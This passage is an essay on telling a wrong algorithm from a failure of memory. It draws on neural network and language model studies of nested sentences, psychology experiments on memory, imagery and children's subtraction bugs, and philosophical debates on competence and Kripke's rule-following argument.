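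Like people, the networks have more difficulty as nesting gets deeper. They also match how people cope with different verb orders. In some Dutch constructions, the verbs come in the same order as their nouns, so lines joining each pair cross. Bach and colleagues asked Dutch speakers to rate how easy these sentences were to understand, and asked German speakers to rate German sentences with the nested order. They subtracted the ratings of simpler paraphrases to allow for sentence length. The two languages were equally difficult with one level of embedding, but the Dutch sentences were easier with two. Christiansen and MacDonald's networks showed the same pattern. This is a problem for the idea that people use a small stack, because a stack returns the latest noun first, which suits the German order and not the Dutch one.

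The networks also had lower error on English sentences with the middle verb missing, which is why Christiansen and MacDonald expected people to prefer such sentences. Nobody had programmed this error pattern into the networks. Their structure favours connections between nearby words, and they can overcome this only by learning from examples.

Christiansen and Chater also argue from differences between people and between languages. Some languages may not have recursion at all. People with more education understand complicated sentences better, and children acquire recursive constructions gradually, one at a time. If everybody had the same unlimited competence and only memory restricted its use, they argue, speakers of different languages would need different biological limits on memory, which is very unlikely.

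This is a good objection to a universal limit on the number of clauses, but a weaker one to a limit on memory, because languages can differ in how much memory each clause requires. For example, German articles often show whether a noun is the subject or the object, so a German reader may have less to work out from the order of the nouns and could then handle more clauses with the same memory.

The networks' success depended partly on commas. Engelmann and Vasishth trained ten networks on sentences from an English grammar and ten on sentences from a German one. After three passes through 10,000 sentences, the English networks showed the missing-verb illusion and the German ones didn't, as with people. But written German requires commas around relative clauses, and when Engelmann and Vasishth removed them, the German networks showed the illusion too. Experience with German verb position, which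 was supposed to be what mattered, was not enough to prevent it. Adding commas to English didn't remove the illusion in the networks, and Vasishth and colleagues had found the same in people. Engelmann and Vasishth point to Hindi as a useful test, since its relative clauses end in verbs but don't require commas.

A match at two levels doesn't settle the original question either. People and networks might agree only up to the depth that people can manage, just as the counter and the table agreed until the memory grew. Adding memory to a simple recurrent network means adding connections that need their own training, so it isn't clear what the network's competence would be beyond its present limit. Christiansen and Chater take this as a reason to stop looking for such a competence, while defenders of Chomsky's distinction can reply that the networks differ from people in this respect. Philosophers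 disagree about whether an idealised competence describes anything in a speaker's head.

### Capacity or experience

The same disagreement arises over easier sentences with only one nested clause. "The reporter who the senator attacked admitted the error" is harder than "The reporter who attacked the senator admitted the error", especially for people with a low reading span, a measure of how much they can remember while reading. Just and Carpenter's 1992 theory attributes this to limited working memory, which leaves some readers with less capacity for the harder construction.

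MacDonald and Christiansen (2002) argued that capacity and experience with language are not independent, and that high-span and low-span readers might differ in how much they have read. Konieczny, Ruh and Müller, in *What's in an error?*, describe MacDonald and Christiansen's simulation, which compared simple recurrent networks of the same size after one, two and three passes through 10,000 sentences. "Who attacked the senator" follows the usual English order of subject, verb and object, so the networks could handle it early on by applying what they had learned from simple sentences. "Who the senator attacked" has an irregular order, and the networks' error on it fell as training continued. With more training, the networks went from resembling low-span readers to resembling high-span readers, without being given a larger memory.

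This clearly shows that a difference in experience can look like a difference in capacity. Konieczny and colleagues then investigated why the networks had made the errors. They trained ten similar networks with a vocabulary of 30 words and looked at which next words each one predicted. After one pass, when a network had read a noun phrase, "that" and another noun phrase, its strongest prediction was that the sentence would end. No sentence can end there, because neither noun has a verb yet. The networks seemed to treat "that" as a verb like "chased", which would make the words a complete sentence. In their internal states, "that" was much more similar to the verbs after the first pass than after the third, which supports this explanation.

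So the networks that stood in for low-span readers had a flaw that those readers don't share, since adults know that "that" isn't a verb, whatever their span. The overall error could not reveal this flaw, because it rises both when a network hasn't learned the grammar and when it has learned the grammar but has trouble processing a sentence. Some of the other mistakes were just as implausible for people. Even after the third pass, the networks gave considerable weight to the possibility that the sentence would end before its main verb. Konieczny and colleagues concluded that a flaw in one simulation doesn't refute the general hypothesis, and they still considered experience a likely cause of differences between readers.

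### Memory that fills in the gaps

*What Limits Our Capacity to Process Nested Long-Range Dependencies in Sentence Comprehension?*, by Lakretz, Dehaene and King, reviews the main explanations for why complex sentences are hard to process. Some memory-based theories hold that a complex sentence uses up a limited resource. Others hold that each word triggers a search for the earlier words it belongs with, and that similar words interfere with the search. Expectation-based theories attribute the difficulty to how unlikely a construction is in the language.

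Hahn and colleagues combine memory with expectation. In their model, a reader forgets some of the words in a sentence and uses knowledge of the language to guess what they were. The difficulty of the next word *w* is

difficulty(*w*) = −log P(*w* | *c*′) = −log Σ P(*w* | *c*) P(*c* | *c*′)

where *c*′ is what remains in memory, and the sum runs over every context *c* that the reader might really have seen. A word is hard if the reader's reconstruction of the context makes it unlikely. The language model GPT-2 supplies the probabilities. A further program chooses which words to retain so that upcoming words are as predictable as possible while the average number retained stays below a limit, an application of resource rationality. Recent words and rare words have the best chance of staying in memory.

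Suppose someone reads "The report that the doctor annoyed the patient was surprising" and forgets the word "that". They might reconstruct the beginning as "The report by the doctor annoyed the patient", which is already a complete sentence, so "was" would surprise them. The word "fact" is followed by "that" about 70% of the time, compared with 0.7% for "report", so replacing "report" with "fact" should help the reader recover the nested clause and expect the last verb.

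In the first experiment, 100 English speakers read sentences by choosing each next word over an unsuitable alternative. They took 217 milliseconds longer on the final verb with two nested clauses than with one. With a nested clause, they were 166 milliseconds faster after "fact" than after "report". With no nested clause, as in "The fact was surprising", they were 297 milliseconds slower after "fact", presumably because they expected "that". A theory that assumes readers remember context perfectly predicts only the slowing after "fact", and a theory in which difficulty depends only on the distance between related words predicts neither effect of the noun.

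The second experiment, with 200 people, gave similar results and also varied the verb in the nested clause. A report can annoy a patient but can't cure one, so "cured" makes it harder to mistake "report" for the subject of that verb. People read the final verb 96 milliseconds faster after "cured". In the third experiment, people completed beginnings such as "The report that the doctor who the diplomat…". They left out one of the three verbs more often when the first noun was one rarely followed by "that". This held for 80 English speakers, 60 Spanish speakers and 60 German speakers, although the overall error rate differed between the languages.

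These results count against a fixed limit on depth, whether in the grammar or in a stack, because changing one noun or verb can change a sentence's difficulty without changing its depth. They also challenge the idea that human limits emerge from a network's experience alone. GPT-2 had learned a great deal about English, but it didn't reproduce the human pattern when it had the whole context, only when it lost part of it.

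Because the limit is explicit, a researcher can change it while keeping the model's knowledge of English the same. Hahn and colleagues tried average limits from 0 to 20 words. The model behaved as if it had perfect memory at about 17 words or more, and it no longer distinguished the nouns at about 4 or fewer. The human pattern appeared in between. GPT-2's weights stayed the same, but the program worked out again which words to keep for each limit, so the model's strategy changed along with its memory. Knowledge can be separated from memory without an unlimited grammar. In this model, the knowledge consists of GPT-2's probabilities, and GPT-2 may not handle nesting at every depth.

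### Nested agreement in language models

Researchers have separately disputed whether language models can handle nesting. They usually test this with subject-verb agreement. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", "holds" must agree with "man" and "are" with "keys". They give a model the words before one of the verbs and check whether it assigns a higher probability to the correct form than to the incorrect one, which a model that guesses would do half the time.

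Lakretz and colleagues first studied this in an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020). Only a few of the network's units could keep track of whether a noun was singular or plural over a long distance. In a nested sentence, the outer noun took up these units, so the network lost track of the inner noun if its verb was also far away. When the inner noun and verb were close together, other units could handle them. People tested on similar sentences in Italian also made more errors on the inner verb, but they did better than chance.

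The network's failure looks very much like a shortage of memory, since it had a working method for one long-distance agreement but no capacity for a second. Training had produced this limit by assigning the job to only a few of the network's many units. Training on more deeply nested data may not remove it. In a related experiment with artificial languages, recurrent networks trained on up to five levels of nesting still failed at greater depths.

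An experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) helps locate the source of such errors. They trained a probe to read from an LSTM's internal state whether the subject was singular or plural. When the network got a sentence wrong, they adjusted the state slightly to move the probe's reading towards the correct number, and the network's accuracy improved. At least some of the errors therefore came from a faulty record of the subject's number, and the network was able to use a better one.

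Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, repeated the test in English with four sizes of GPT-2. On sentences like "The keys that the man holds are…", the models made almost no errors on the inner verb, and the largest was close to perfect on both verbs. Adding a three-word phrase such as "near the cabinet" brought accuracy on the inner verb below chance in one condition, where the inner noun was singular and the nouns on either side of it were plural. For example, after "The keys that the man near the cabinets…", the models tended to predict "hold" rather than "holds". They still did better than chance on the outer verb, although it was further from its noun.

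A model that had only lost "man" would score about at chance. Accuracy was below chance, so the plural nouns must have influenced the choice of verb, perhaps along with the bias towards plural verbs that Lakretz and colleagues found in every model. A transformer's attention heads can also access earlier positions directly, and a sentence this short fits easily within GPT-2's context window. The difficulty seems to lie in selecting the right noun, as in theories that attribute failures of human memory to interference.

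Lakretz and colleagues concluded that transformers have a shortcoming in recursive processing that people don't share. Andrew Lampinen (2023) objected that the comparison was unfair. As Millière recounts, the people in the earlier study had received instructions, examples and feedback, while the models had no preparation. When Lampinen gave Chinchilla, a larger transformer, several example sentences before each test, it did better than the people, even in the hardest conditions. Lampinen also reanalysed the human results and found that people seemed to perform near chance the first few times they met the difficult structures, even after their training.

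Chinchilla's size alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, because GPT-3, also far larger than GPT-2, had failed to beat chance in the same condition without examples. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, treat the lack of examples as an extra demand of the task that had hidden the models' competence. They add that with examples, models also did well on sentences with deeper nesting than anyone had tested in people.

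The examples didn't change Chinchilla's weights or the size of the machine, so the network must already have been able to produce the right answers in some circumstances. It's less clear whether the examples led the model to use an algorithm for nested agreement that it had acquired in training or gave it a pattern to copy for sentences of that form. The same doubt applies to people who start near chance and improve over a few trials. Lampinen's result removes the evidence for a human advantage, but it doesn't show that people and models succeed in the same way.

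Newer work has narrowed the gap further and made it harder to treat people as the standard. Dentella and colleagues (2023) asked versions of GPT-3 whether sentences were grammatical and got poor answers. Hu and colleagues (2024) used the same sentences but compared the probabilities that models gave to grammatical and ungrammatical versions. The models scored at or near the maximum on most constructions, but not on centre-embedding, where people were also near chance.

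But better language models are not necessarily better models of human performance. Millière describes a 2022 study by Shain and colleagues in which the smallest GPT-2 model predicted how long people take to read words significantly better than GPT-3 did, even though larger models are better at predicting the next word. Large models also rarely make grammatical mistakes, which people make regularly.

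## How psychologists tell a wrong algorithm from a failed execution

A model can match people's answers, and even their mistakes, without working the way people do. Zenon Pylyshyn, who wrote the 1988 critique of neural networks with Fodor, therefore wanted a psychological model to do more than produce the same output as people. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same output for every input, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm and run it on the same basic machinery.

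Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, discusses an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. A computer receives the numbers 1 to 6 and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126. It might be computing

(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)(*n* − 5) + *n*

which correctly predicts that it will return 727 for 7. But the programmer might have ended the formula with "+ (2*n* − *n*)" instead of "+ *n*", and no output would ever reveal this. Flanagan was willing to accept both formulas as explanations. Buller objects that they describe different sequences of internal states, so they can't both be true of the computer. The difference hardly matters to someone who only wants to predict the outputs of a computer that works properly. It could matter when the computer fails, because the longer version has an extra intermediate result to store and might run out of room sooner.

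### Functional architecture

Pylyshyn used the term "functional architecture" for the operations that a system performs directly, without breaking them down into simpler mental steps. He compared specifying it to "providing a manual that defines some programming language" (quoted in the textbook *What Is Cognitive Psychology?*). *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture* (Varma, 2014) compares two architectures for modelling thought, ACT-R and 4CAPS. Both use rules that apply when their conditions are met, but ACT-R applies one rule at a time while 4CAPS applies every matching rule at once, so the same task can take a different number of steps in each.

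We can't look up which operations are part of the human mind's fixed architecture, so Pylyshyn proposed a test. If changing people's beliefs or goals changes how an operation works, in a way that makes sense given the new beliefs or goals, the operation is cognitively penetrable and isn't part of the fixed architecture. Harnad (2000), in *Re: Pylyshyn on Cognitive Architecture*, gives the moon illusion as an example of something impenetrable. The moon looks larger near the horizon than high in the sky, even to people who know that its size hasn't changed.

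In the 47 × 36 example, telling the student who drops carries to add them should change the next answer. Telling the forgetful student to remember the 282 probably won't help much, because the store's capacity is part of the architecture. Suggesting that the student keep repeating "282" might help, but it would change the algorithm rather than enlarge the store.

The test is better at excluding operations from the architecture than at showing that they belong to it. Most literate adults can't help reading a familiar word when they look at it, although they had to learn to read. A well-practised algorithm can therefore be as unresponsive to changes in belief as the architecture is. Psychologists often look for supporting evidence from biology, which can take a long time to arrive. In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz popularised the theory that colour vision relies on three kinds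 of detector, but he admitted that there was no anatomical evidence for them. Researchers didn't identify them as three kinds of receptor in the retina until the twentieth century.

### The dispute over mental images

The best-known use of Pylyshyn's test concerned mental images. Stephen Kosslyn asked people to memorise a map, picture it, and focus on one location. He then named another location, and they scanned their image until they reached it. The further apart the two locations were on the map, the longer people took. Kosslyn concluded that the architecture gives mental images a spatial layout, so crossing a greater distance takes more time whatever the person believes.

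Pylyshyn thought people took longer to imagine looking across longer distances on a map because of how they understood the task. They knew that this takes longer with a real map, and he thought they were acting out that knowledge.

Liam Bannon tested this by changing the instructions. He first repeated Kosslyn's result by telling people to press a button when they "arrived" at the second place. When he instead asked for the compass direction of the second place from the first, on the same kind of map, the time people took no longer depended on the distance. *What Is Cognitive Psychology?* concludes that the scanning times change with people's beliefs about the task, so they don't come from a basic property of imagery.

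That conclusion goes a little beyond the result. In a reply published alongside Pylyshyn's 1981 critique, Kosslyn distinguished the medium that holds an image, which he took to be fixed, from what people choose to do with the image. People can answer some questions about an image without scanning it. If Bannon's participants worked out the compass bearing some other way, distance should have made no difference, even if scanning a longer distance always takes more time.

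Kosslyn's side therefore needed an effect of distance in a task where nobody had mentioned scanning. Ronald Finke and Steven Pinker reported one in 1982. They showed people a pattern of dots, removed it, and then showed an arrow in an empty field. People had to say whether the arrow pointed to a place where a dot had been, and they took longer when the dot had been further away. So the instructions alone probably don't produce the effect. Pylyshyn could still answer that people chose to imagine something moving along the line of the arrow and knew how long that should take. Such beliefs about one's own eyesight are very hard to change, so his test is difficult to apply to them.

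Harnad adds that a mind could rotate an imagined object by calculating with coordinates, but that this might require a far larger brain than keeping an internal copy with the object's shape. If so, a limit on brain size would help explain why people use mental images.

Whatever the truth about images, Bannon's experiment is a warning that people who answer slowly or wrongly may be doing something other than what the experimenter intended, and doing it well. The same may happen when language models follow the wrong version of a memory task. A researcher should rule out this possibility before blaming either the algorithm or the memory that runs it.

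### Solution times

Pylyshyn recommended identifying the algorithm people use by looking at how long they take on different problems, what mistakes they make, and what intermediate states they pass through. Problems that are hard for people should also be hard for a good model.

Saul Sternberg's memory experiments in the 1960s are the standard example of using response times to identify an algorithm. People saw a list of one to six digits and, two seconds later, a single digit, and had to say whether it was on the list. Each additional item on the list slowed them by about the same amount, as if they were checking the items one after another. If they stopped when they found a match, they would check all *s* items when the digit was absent but only (*s* + 1)/2 on average when it was present. The time for "yes" answers should then rise half as steeply with list length as the time for "no" answers.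 Sternberg found that the two rose equally steeply, and concluded that people check the whole list even after finding the digit.

Buller takes this to show that the brain is somewhat inefficient. Sternberg thought an exhaustive search was more efficient, and he may have been right, depending on the architecture. If it takes longer to check whether there has been a match than to make another comparison, it's quicker to check once at the end.

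The times may not even show that people check items one after another. James Townsend pointed out in the early 1970s that a search that compares every item at once can produce the same pattern if the items share a fixed processing capacity, because each comparison slows down as the list gets longer. Rising times can therefore come from an algorithm with more steps or from a limited resource divided among more items, which is the distinction the experiment was supposed to help draw.

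Buller's main objection, which is more general, is that solution times can be evidence for one algorithm over another only if each type of computational step corresponds to a type of brain process. If different processes could carry out the same step on different occasions, we would have no reason to expect the step to take the same time on each occasion, and counting steps would be little help in predicting how long a problem should take.

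### Predictable errors in arithmetic

Errors can be more informative if the researcher examines the wrong answers instead of just counting them. Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, describe a boy whose teacher believed for much of the school year that his arithmetic was random. When the digits in a column added up to ten or more, he wrote down the 1 that he should have carried and ignored the other digit. He answered 87 + 93 with 11. In a word problem about a family that had driven 2,975 miles and had 1,828 still to go, he correctly chose to add the numbers but got 3,191 instead of 4,803. The teacher, who saw only the answer, decided that he had trouble with word problems too. He made the same mistake in multiplication.

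Brown and Burton then studied subtraction on a much larger scale. Children make so many different mistakes in subtraction that a single problem can separate several bugs. A child with the most common bug, Smaller-From-Larger, subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. For 254 − 118, this child answers 144 instead of 136, because 8 − 4 = 4, 5 − 1 = 4 and 2 − 1 = 1. The table shows the answers that this and other bugs would produce on a new problem, along with the number of tests on which a later study found only that bug.

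| Bug | What the child does | 254 − 118 | 503 − 286 | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Subtracts correctly | 136 | 217 | |
| Smaller-From-Larger | Takes the smaller digit from the larger | 144 | 383 | 103 |
| Stops-Borrow-At-Zero | Adds ten to a column, but takes nothing from the next column if it has a zero on top | 136 | 227 | 34 |
| Borrow-No-Decrement | Adds ten to a column without taking one from the next | 146 | 327 | 10 |
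| Zero-Instead-of-Borrow | Writes 0 in any column that needs borrowing | 140 | 300 | 1 |

A slip does not let us predict a child's other answers in this way. A child who knows the procedure might work out 14 − 8 as 5 and answer 135, but we have no reason to expect the same mistake the next time 14 − 8 comes up.

*Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition* (VanLehn, 1983) reported a study of 1,147 subtraction tests. Burton's program Debuggy searched for the bug or set of bugs that best reproduced each child's answers. It found no errors on 112 tests and attributed the errors on 239 others to slips alone. It diagnosed bugs on 375, sometimes along with slips, and could not analyse the remaining 421. Bugs therefore helped explain about 36% of the tests that contained errors. *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992) reported that the various programs researchers had written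 to diagnose subtraction errors failed on roughly half of the children.

VanLehn attributes Debuggy's failures mainly to students making too many slips. A test of 20 problems is often too short to find a bug among the slips. Debuggy may also find bugs that aren't there. The 375 diagnoses included 134 different bugs or combinations of bugs, 99 of which occurred only once. With more than a hundred bugs to combine and some allowance for slips, a program could probably fit a few tests by luck.

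Smaller-From-Larger would be hard to explain in this way, since it was the whole diagnosis on 103 tests. Some rarer bugs also have independent support. VanLehn built a program, Sierra, that learned subtraction from a sequence of lessons and predicted which bugs children would acquire. He added 44 new bugs to Debuggy's list to describe Sierra's output, then ran Debuggy on the children's tests again. It found six of the new bugs, two of them on seven tests each. VanLehn and two other analysts had missed these six when they searched the tests by hand. Children had 25 of the 49 bugs that Sierra predicted, along with 51 that it didn't predict.

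VanLehn also explains how a careful child can learn a wrong algorithm. Every subtraction curriculum he knew of introduced borrowing with two-column problems, such as 65 − 19, where the column to borrow from is both the next one to the left and the leftmost. A child who learns to borrow from the leftmost column gets every such problem right, but then answers 365 − 109 with 166 instead of 256. On six tests, Debuggy found this bug and no others.

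### Why bugs change

A child's bug is often gone the next day, although it should persist if it is part of the child's algorithm. Brown and VanLehn explain this by separating the gap in a child's knowledge from what the child does about it. A child who hasn't learned to borrow gets stuck at 4 − 8 in the units column of 254 − 118. A computer program would stop there, but children tend to improvise. They may swap the digits, which produces the bug called Smaller-From-Larger, leave the column blank, or give up on the problem. They may also think of the numbers as objects and answer 0, because someone with four apples has none left if a friend takes eight.

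Brown and VanLehn call the sticking point an impasse and the improvisation a repair. Their theory predicts that a child may change from one bug to another, as long as both are repairs to the same impasse. It also led them to expect a pause the first time a child reaches an impasse. They admitted that a lack of pauses wouldn't refute the theory, because improvising might be as fast as following the procedure.

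VanLehn tested the prediction about changing bugs by giving 67 children two closely matched tests on consecutive days, with no teaching in between. Thirty-five made no errors or only slips. Of the other 32, just three had the same bugs on both days, while twelve had the same impasses but repaired them differently. For another thirteen, impasses appeared or disappeared between the tests, which the theory doesn't explain. VanLehn could not analyse the errors of the remaining four. He did this analysis by hand because Debuggy couldn't track changing bugs, and he acknowledged that, unlike the program, he might hope to find bugs that suited his theory.

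A researcher who counts an error as a slip unless the child repeats the same wrong answer would therefore misjudge many of these children. A child who answers 254 − 118 with 144 on Monday and 140 on Tuesday may have had the same gap in knowledge on both days. To diagnose that gap, the researcher has to look for errors that recur at the same step and check that each answer could come from a plausible way around that step.

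A sound algorithm can also produce regular errors when its execution fails, as happens with overflow in computers. In experiments that show letters very briefly, people mistake E for F more often than F for E. *What Is Cognitive Psychology?* explains this with a model that identifies a letter by gathering its lines. E has all the lines of F and one more at the bottom, so missing a line can turn E into F. The model's method is sound, but its errors are uneven because some letters have more lines to miss.

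### Intermediate steps

Researchers can sometimes see where a calculation goes wrong by asking people to think aloud. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon did this with puzzles such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit and D is 5. They divided one person's transcript into 238 states of knowledge and inferred 14 rules for moving between them. A program that used these rules reproduced about 80% of the states and moves. But the rules came from the same transcript, so the program describes one person's work more than it predicts it. People may also take steps that they don't put into words.

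An incomplete record may be enough for a diagnosis. If a student multiplying 47 by 36 says "282", later says "1,410", and then asks what the first number was, the problem is clearly memory. A student who says "six sevens are 42, put down the 2" and never mentions the 4 again probably has a bug.

Written work supplies similar evidence, but even a complete set of marks may not identify the algorithm. VanLehn gives an example with borrowing across a zero. To start on 503 − 86, many children add ten to the 3, add ten to the 0, take one from the 5, and take one from the 10 that has replaced the 0. They could be using either of these procedures:

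- Borrow from the next column. If it contains a zero, first apply the whole borrowing procedure to that column, then come back and finish.
- Move left, adding ten to each zero, until there is a digit to take one from. Then move right, taking one from each column, until back at the start.

Both procedures produce the same marks in the same order. The recursive procedure, which applies itself to the next column, needs a stack to keep track of unfinished borrowing, whereas the two-sweep procedure needs to store only where it began. VanLehn prefers the recursive one because, in his theory of learning, a lesson can add only one new choice between actions to a child's procedure. The recursive procedure contains one such choice and the two-sweep procedure contains two.

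His preference implies that children's stack would have no obvious limit, since they can borrow across any number of zeros. Most people can't follow a sentence with three nested clauses, so VanLehn infers that borrowing and understanding sentences don't use the same stack. The child's marks on the paper may help explain the difference, because they show which columns are unfinished.

### Adding and removing load

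Besides watching people do a task, experimenters can change how much it demands of memory without changing the problem. Graham Hitch did this in 1978 with sums that people heard and added in their heads. Most people began with the units. Some had to write the answer from left to right, so they had to remember the units digit until they had worked out the rest. Others could write each digit as soon as they had it. People made more errors on digits they had to hold for longer. They were also more likely to forget a digit of the original problem if more steps came before they needed it.

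Hitch explained the errors with a simple model of forgetting. In a version of this idea, each further step has a probability *p* of destroying a stored digit, so the digit survives *k* steps with probability

(1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 5%, a person loses the digit 5% of the time after one step and 19% of the time after four. This increase in errors is good evidence of failed execution, because the correct digit is the same whether people write it immediately or later. Someone who never learned to carry would get it wrong in both cases. It's harder to tell whether people forget the digit because time passes or because later numbers interfere with it, since more steps also take more time.

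A second task can also use up memory, as repeating a word did for Furst and Hitch's students once the problem had disappeared from view. In another of their experiments, a task that required constant switching between two sequences caused trouble even when the problem stayed visible, and more trouble when there were more carries. So keeping the digits in view removes the need to remember them, but controlling the carrying still takes memory.

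Using two different tasks makes the result much easier to interpret. With only one, distraction alone might explain the students' extra errors. A second task can also push people to use an easier method, in which case the experiment reveals an algorithm they wouldn't normally use.

External aids such as paper instead reduce the load on memory. The children in the subtraction studies worked on paper, and Smaller-From-Larger was still common, which is strong evidence that forgotten digits weren't the cause. Ordinary school lessons also allow a comparison between working with and without paper. According to VanLehn, teachers who introduce sums like 3 + 4 + 5 first have children write down the 7, and only later ask them to keep it in their heads.

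A memory aid can also cause errors. Brown and colleagues describe a child who answers 328 + 917 with 1,345 instead of 1,245, because the child adds the 1 carried from the units to both the tens and the hundreds. They suggest that a child might keep track of carries on raised fingers and forget to lower them. Although the fingers aid memory, a child who never lowers them has a wrong algorithm for using them.

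### Which diagnosis the evidence supports

| Evidence | Wrong algorithm | Failed execution |
|---|---|---|
| New problems | A faulty procedure predicts which answers will be wrong, and often their digits | Errors are scattered, or most common where the load is heaviest |
| Matched problems on another day | The same errors, or different repairs at the same step | Errors move to other problems |
| Solution times | Times fit the steps of the faulty procedure | Times fit the correct procedure, and errors increase with the number of steps |
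| Spoken or written steps | A step is missing or wrong whenever it is needed | The right step is there, but a value gets lost or altered |
| A second task that uses memory | The old errors remain, perhaps with slips added | Errors increase where people have to hold or control something |
| Paper, or a problem that stays in view | Most errors remain | Most errors disappear |
| An explanation of the correct step | Errors at that step stop | Little changes |

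The results for new problems and for paper are most useful together, since each can correct the other. People who miss lines in the letter E make a regular pattern of errors that might be mistaken for a bug, but the pattern should disappear when they look at the letter for longer. Working on paper can reduce errors by encouraging a better method, but then the earlier errors should match, digit by digit, what the old method would produce.

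The evidence can also support both diagnoses. VanLehn noticed that some children struggled through the first part of a test, then gave up and used an easier, buggy procedure for the rest. They were following a wrong algorithm by then, but probably because the correct one had become too much effort, so a shorter test might have prevented those errors.

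## Whether a mechanism settles which rule is followed

A teacher who marks 144 wrong as an answer to 254 − 118 assumes that the child is trying to subtract. If the rule were to take the smaller digit from the larger in every column, 144 would be right and the child would have no bug. Usually the teacher can ask the child, or can point to the word "subtraction" at the top of the worksheet. Neither method works for a brain that can't report its own workings, or for a trained network. We can instead examine how the brain or network produces its answers, but philosophers disagree about how far this can settle which rule it is following.

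### Parts, operations and organisation

A mechanistic explanation shows how a system's parts, their activities and their arrangement give the system some capacity. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the arrangement includes order and timing as well as position. The parts of a clock, for example, can't be interchanged the way grains of sand in a pile can.

Robert Cummins gave an influential early version of this idea in the 1970s. He proposed explaining a capacity by breaking it into simpler capacities, as one might break long addition into adding two digits, carrying and moving left. Carl Craver and William Bechtel, among others, later wanted explanations to identify the parts that perform these operations as well. For a calculator, such an explanation would include the circuit that adds one column and the wire that takes the carry to the next.

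By this standard, "the calculator adds" only describes what needs explaining. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes the same point about the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. The law describes how gases behave in general, so it doesn't explain why a gas expands when heated.

Craver counts a part as belonging to a mechanism if intervening on the part changes the mechanism's behavior and intervening on the behavior changes the part. The calculator's carry wire passes this test because cutting it changes the sums, and entering a sum with a carry changes its voltage. In a neural network, patching an internal state tests the first direction, and recording the state while varying the input tests the second. Some philosophers think the idea behind this test is incoherent and have proposed alternatives.

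Millière and Rathkopf point out that a mechanistic explanation selects some of the causes of a system's behaviour and assumes that the rest will stay steady or make little difference. An explanation of how the calculator adds assumes that the battery is charged and the chip isn't too hot, so it is still correct if the battery runs low and the sums come out wrong. It's harder to say whether the number of digits that the calculator can hold is another background condition or a fact about the mechanism.

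### Whether competence theories idealise

Psychologists face the same difficulty when they apply Marr's levels to competence. In *On Explanation in the Cognitive Sciences*, Franks (1995) uses the term "classical cascade" for working down through these levels, from rule to algorithm to hardware. He argues that the cascade often fails when it starts from a theory of competence, because the theory's idealisations either block it or let it go through without explaining cognition.

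If people's grammar allows clauses to be nested to any depth, an algorithm that implements it needs a stack with no limit. No brain contains such a stack, so no brain can implement the algorithm. A theorist could instead describe an ideal brain with unlimited memory. The grammar, algorithm and brain would then fit together, but they would describe a reader who never loses track of a verb, so they wouldn't explain how real people read.

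Patterson replied in 1998 that neither competence nor performance involves idealisation. On this view they are separate systems, so nobody should expect one explanation to cover both. A calculator with an eight-digit display shows the appeal of this view. If its circuits compute a nine-digit sum correctly but the display cuts off a digit, we can describe the circuits without idealising anything, because the display is a separate part.

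Franks answered in *Idealizations, competence and explanation* (1999) that idealisation is inherent in explanations of competence, and that accounts of performance show evidence of it too. He also accused Patterson of confusing a division between explanations with a division between systems. A theorist can describe grammar and memory separately even if the brain doesn't keep them apart.

Patterson's position seems best taken as a claim about how a particular system is built, and it could be true of some systems and false of others. It fits the calculator, and it would fit a person if the grammar were a separate part of the brain that used a general memory. It doesn't fit the simple recurrent networks that Christiansen and Chater trained on nested sentences, because the same connections determine both what the network has learned and how much it can retain.

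Clark (1990), in *Connectionism, competence, and explanation*, writes that researchers who work with neural networks usually see a competence theory as describing an idealised subset of a network's behaviour. In their view, that behaviour does not come from the network containing the knowledge set out in the theory. Clark contrasts this with what he calls a rogue model, in which one of two systems, or one aspect of a single system, does contain that knowledge.

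If a competence theory describes only an idealised subset of behaviour, someone has to choose the subset. A linguist who thinks people have a grammar with unlimited nesting treats their failure with three nested clauses as interference, but a grammar that allows at most two would fit the same behaviour.

### Kripke's adder

Saul Kripke turned this kind of choice into a general problem in a 1982 book on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose someone has so far added only numbers below 57. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes how Kripke's imagined sceptic suggests that this person has been following a different rule all along, called quaddition:

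quaddition of *x* and *y* = *x* + *y* if both are below 57, and 5 otherwise

The person now answers 68 + 57 with 125. The sceptic says that the answer should have been 5, and asks for some fact that shows otherwise. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Every answer the person has given so far fits both addition and quaddition.
2. Any instruction the person remembers, such as "start from the right and carry", could also have had a deviant meaning that makes no difference below 57.
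3. What the person would say if asked covers more cases, but not all of them, because some numbers are too long for anyone to take in before dying. The sceptic can redefine quaddition so that it departs from addition only for those numbers.
4. We can't appeal to what the person would say with a larger brain and a longer life unless we assume that the extra capacity would go into adding, which is what we were trying to establish.

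The sceptic concludes that nothing about the person makes the rule addition rather than quaddition. The problem would remain even if the person had perfect access to everything they have ever done or thought, because the sceptic argues that the fact doesn't exist, not just that we lack evidence for it. Kripke called the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable", and looked for a way to avoid it.

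If the fourth step is right, it undermines claims about competence, because competence is defined as what a system could do without its limits. Engineers avoid this problem by moving an explicit program to a larger computer, but a brain has no separate program to move.

Kripke has a related argument about errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Smith, who reliably answers 28 to 19 + 19 because he doesn't carry. If Smith's rule is whichever one fits the answers he is disposed to give, then his rule is addition without carrying, and 28 is correct. The student who multiplied 47 by 36 and got 1,452 would have no bug either. To preserve the idea of a bug, a theory has to identify which of a person's dispositions reflect the rule and which are mistakes.

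### Malfunction is relative to a program

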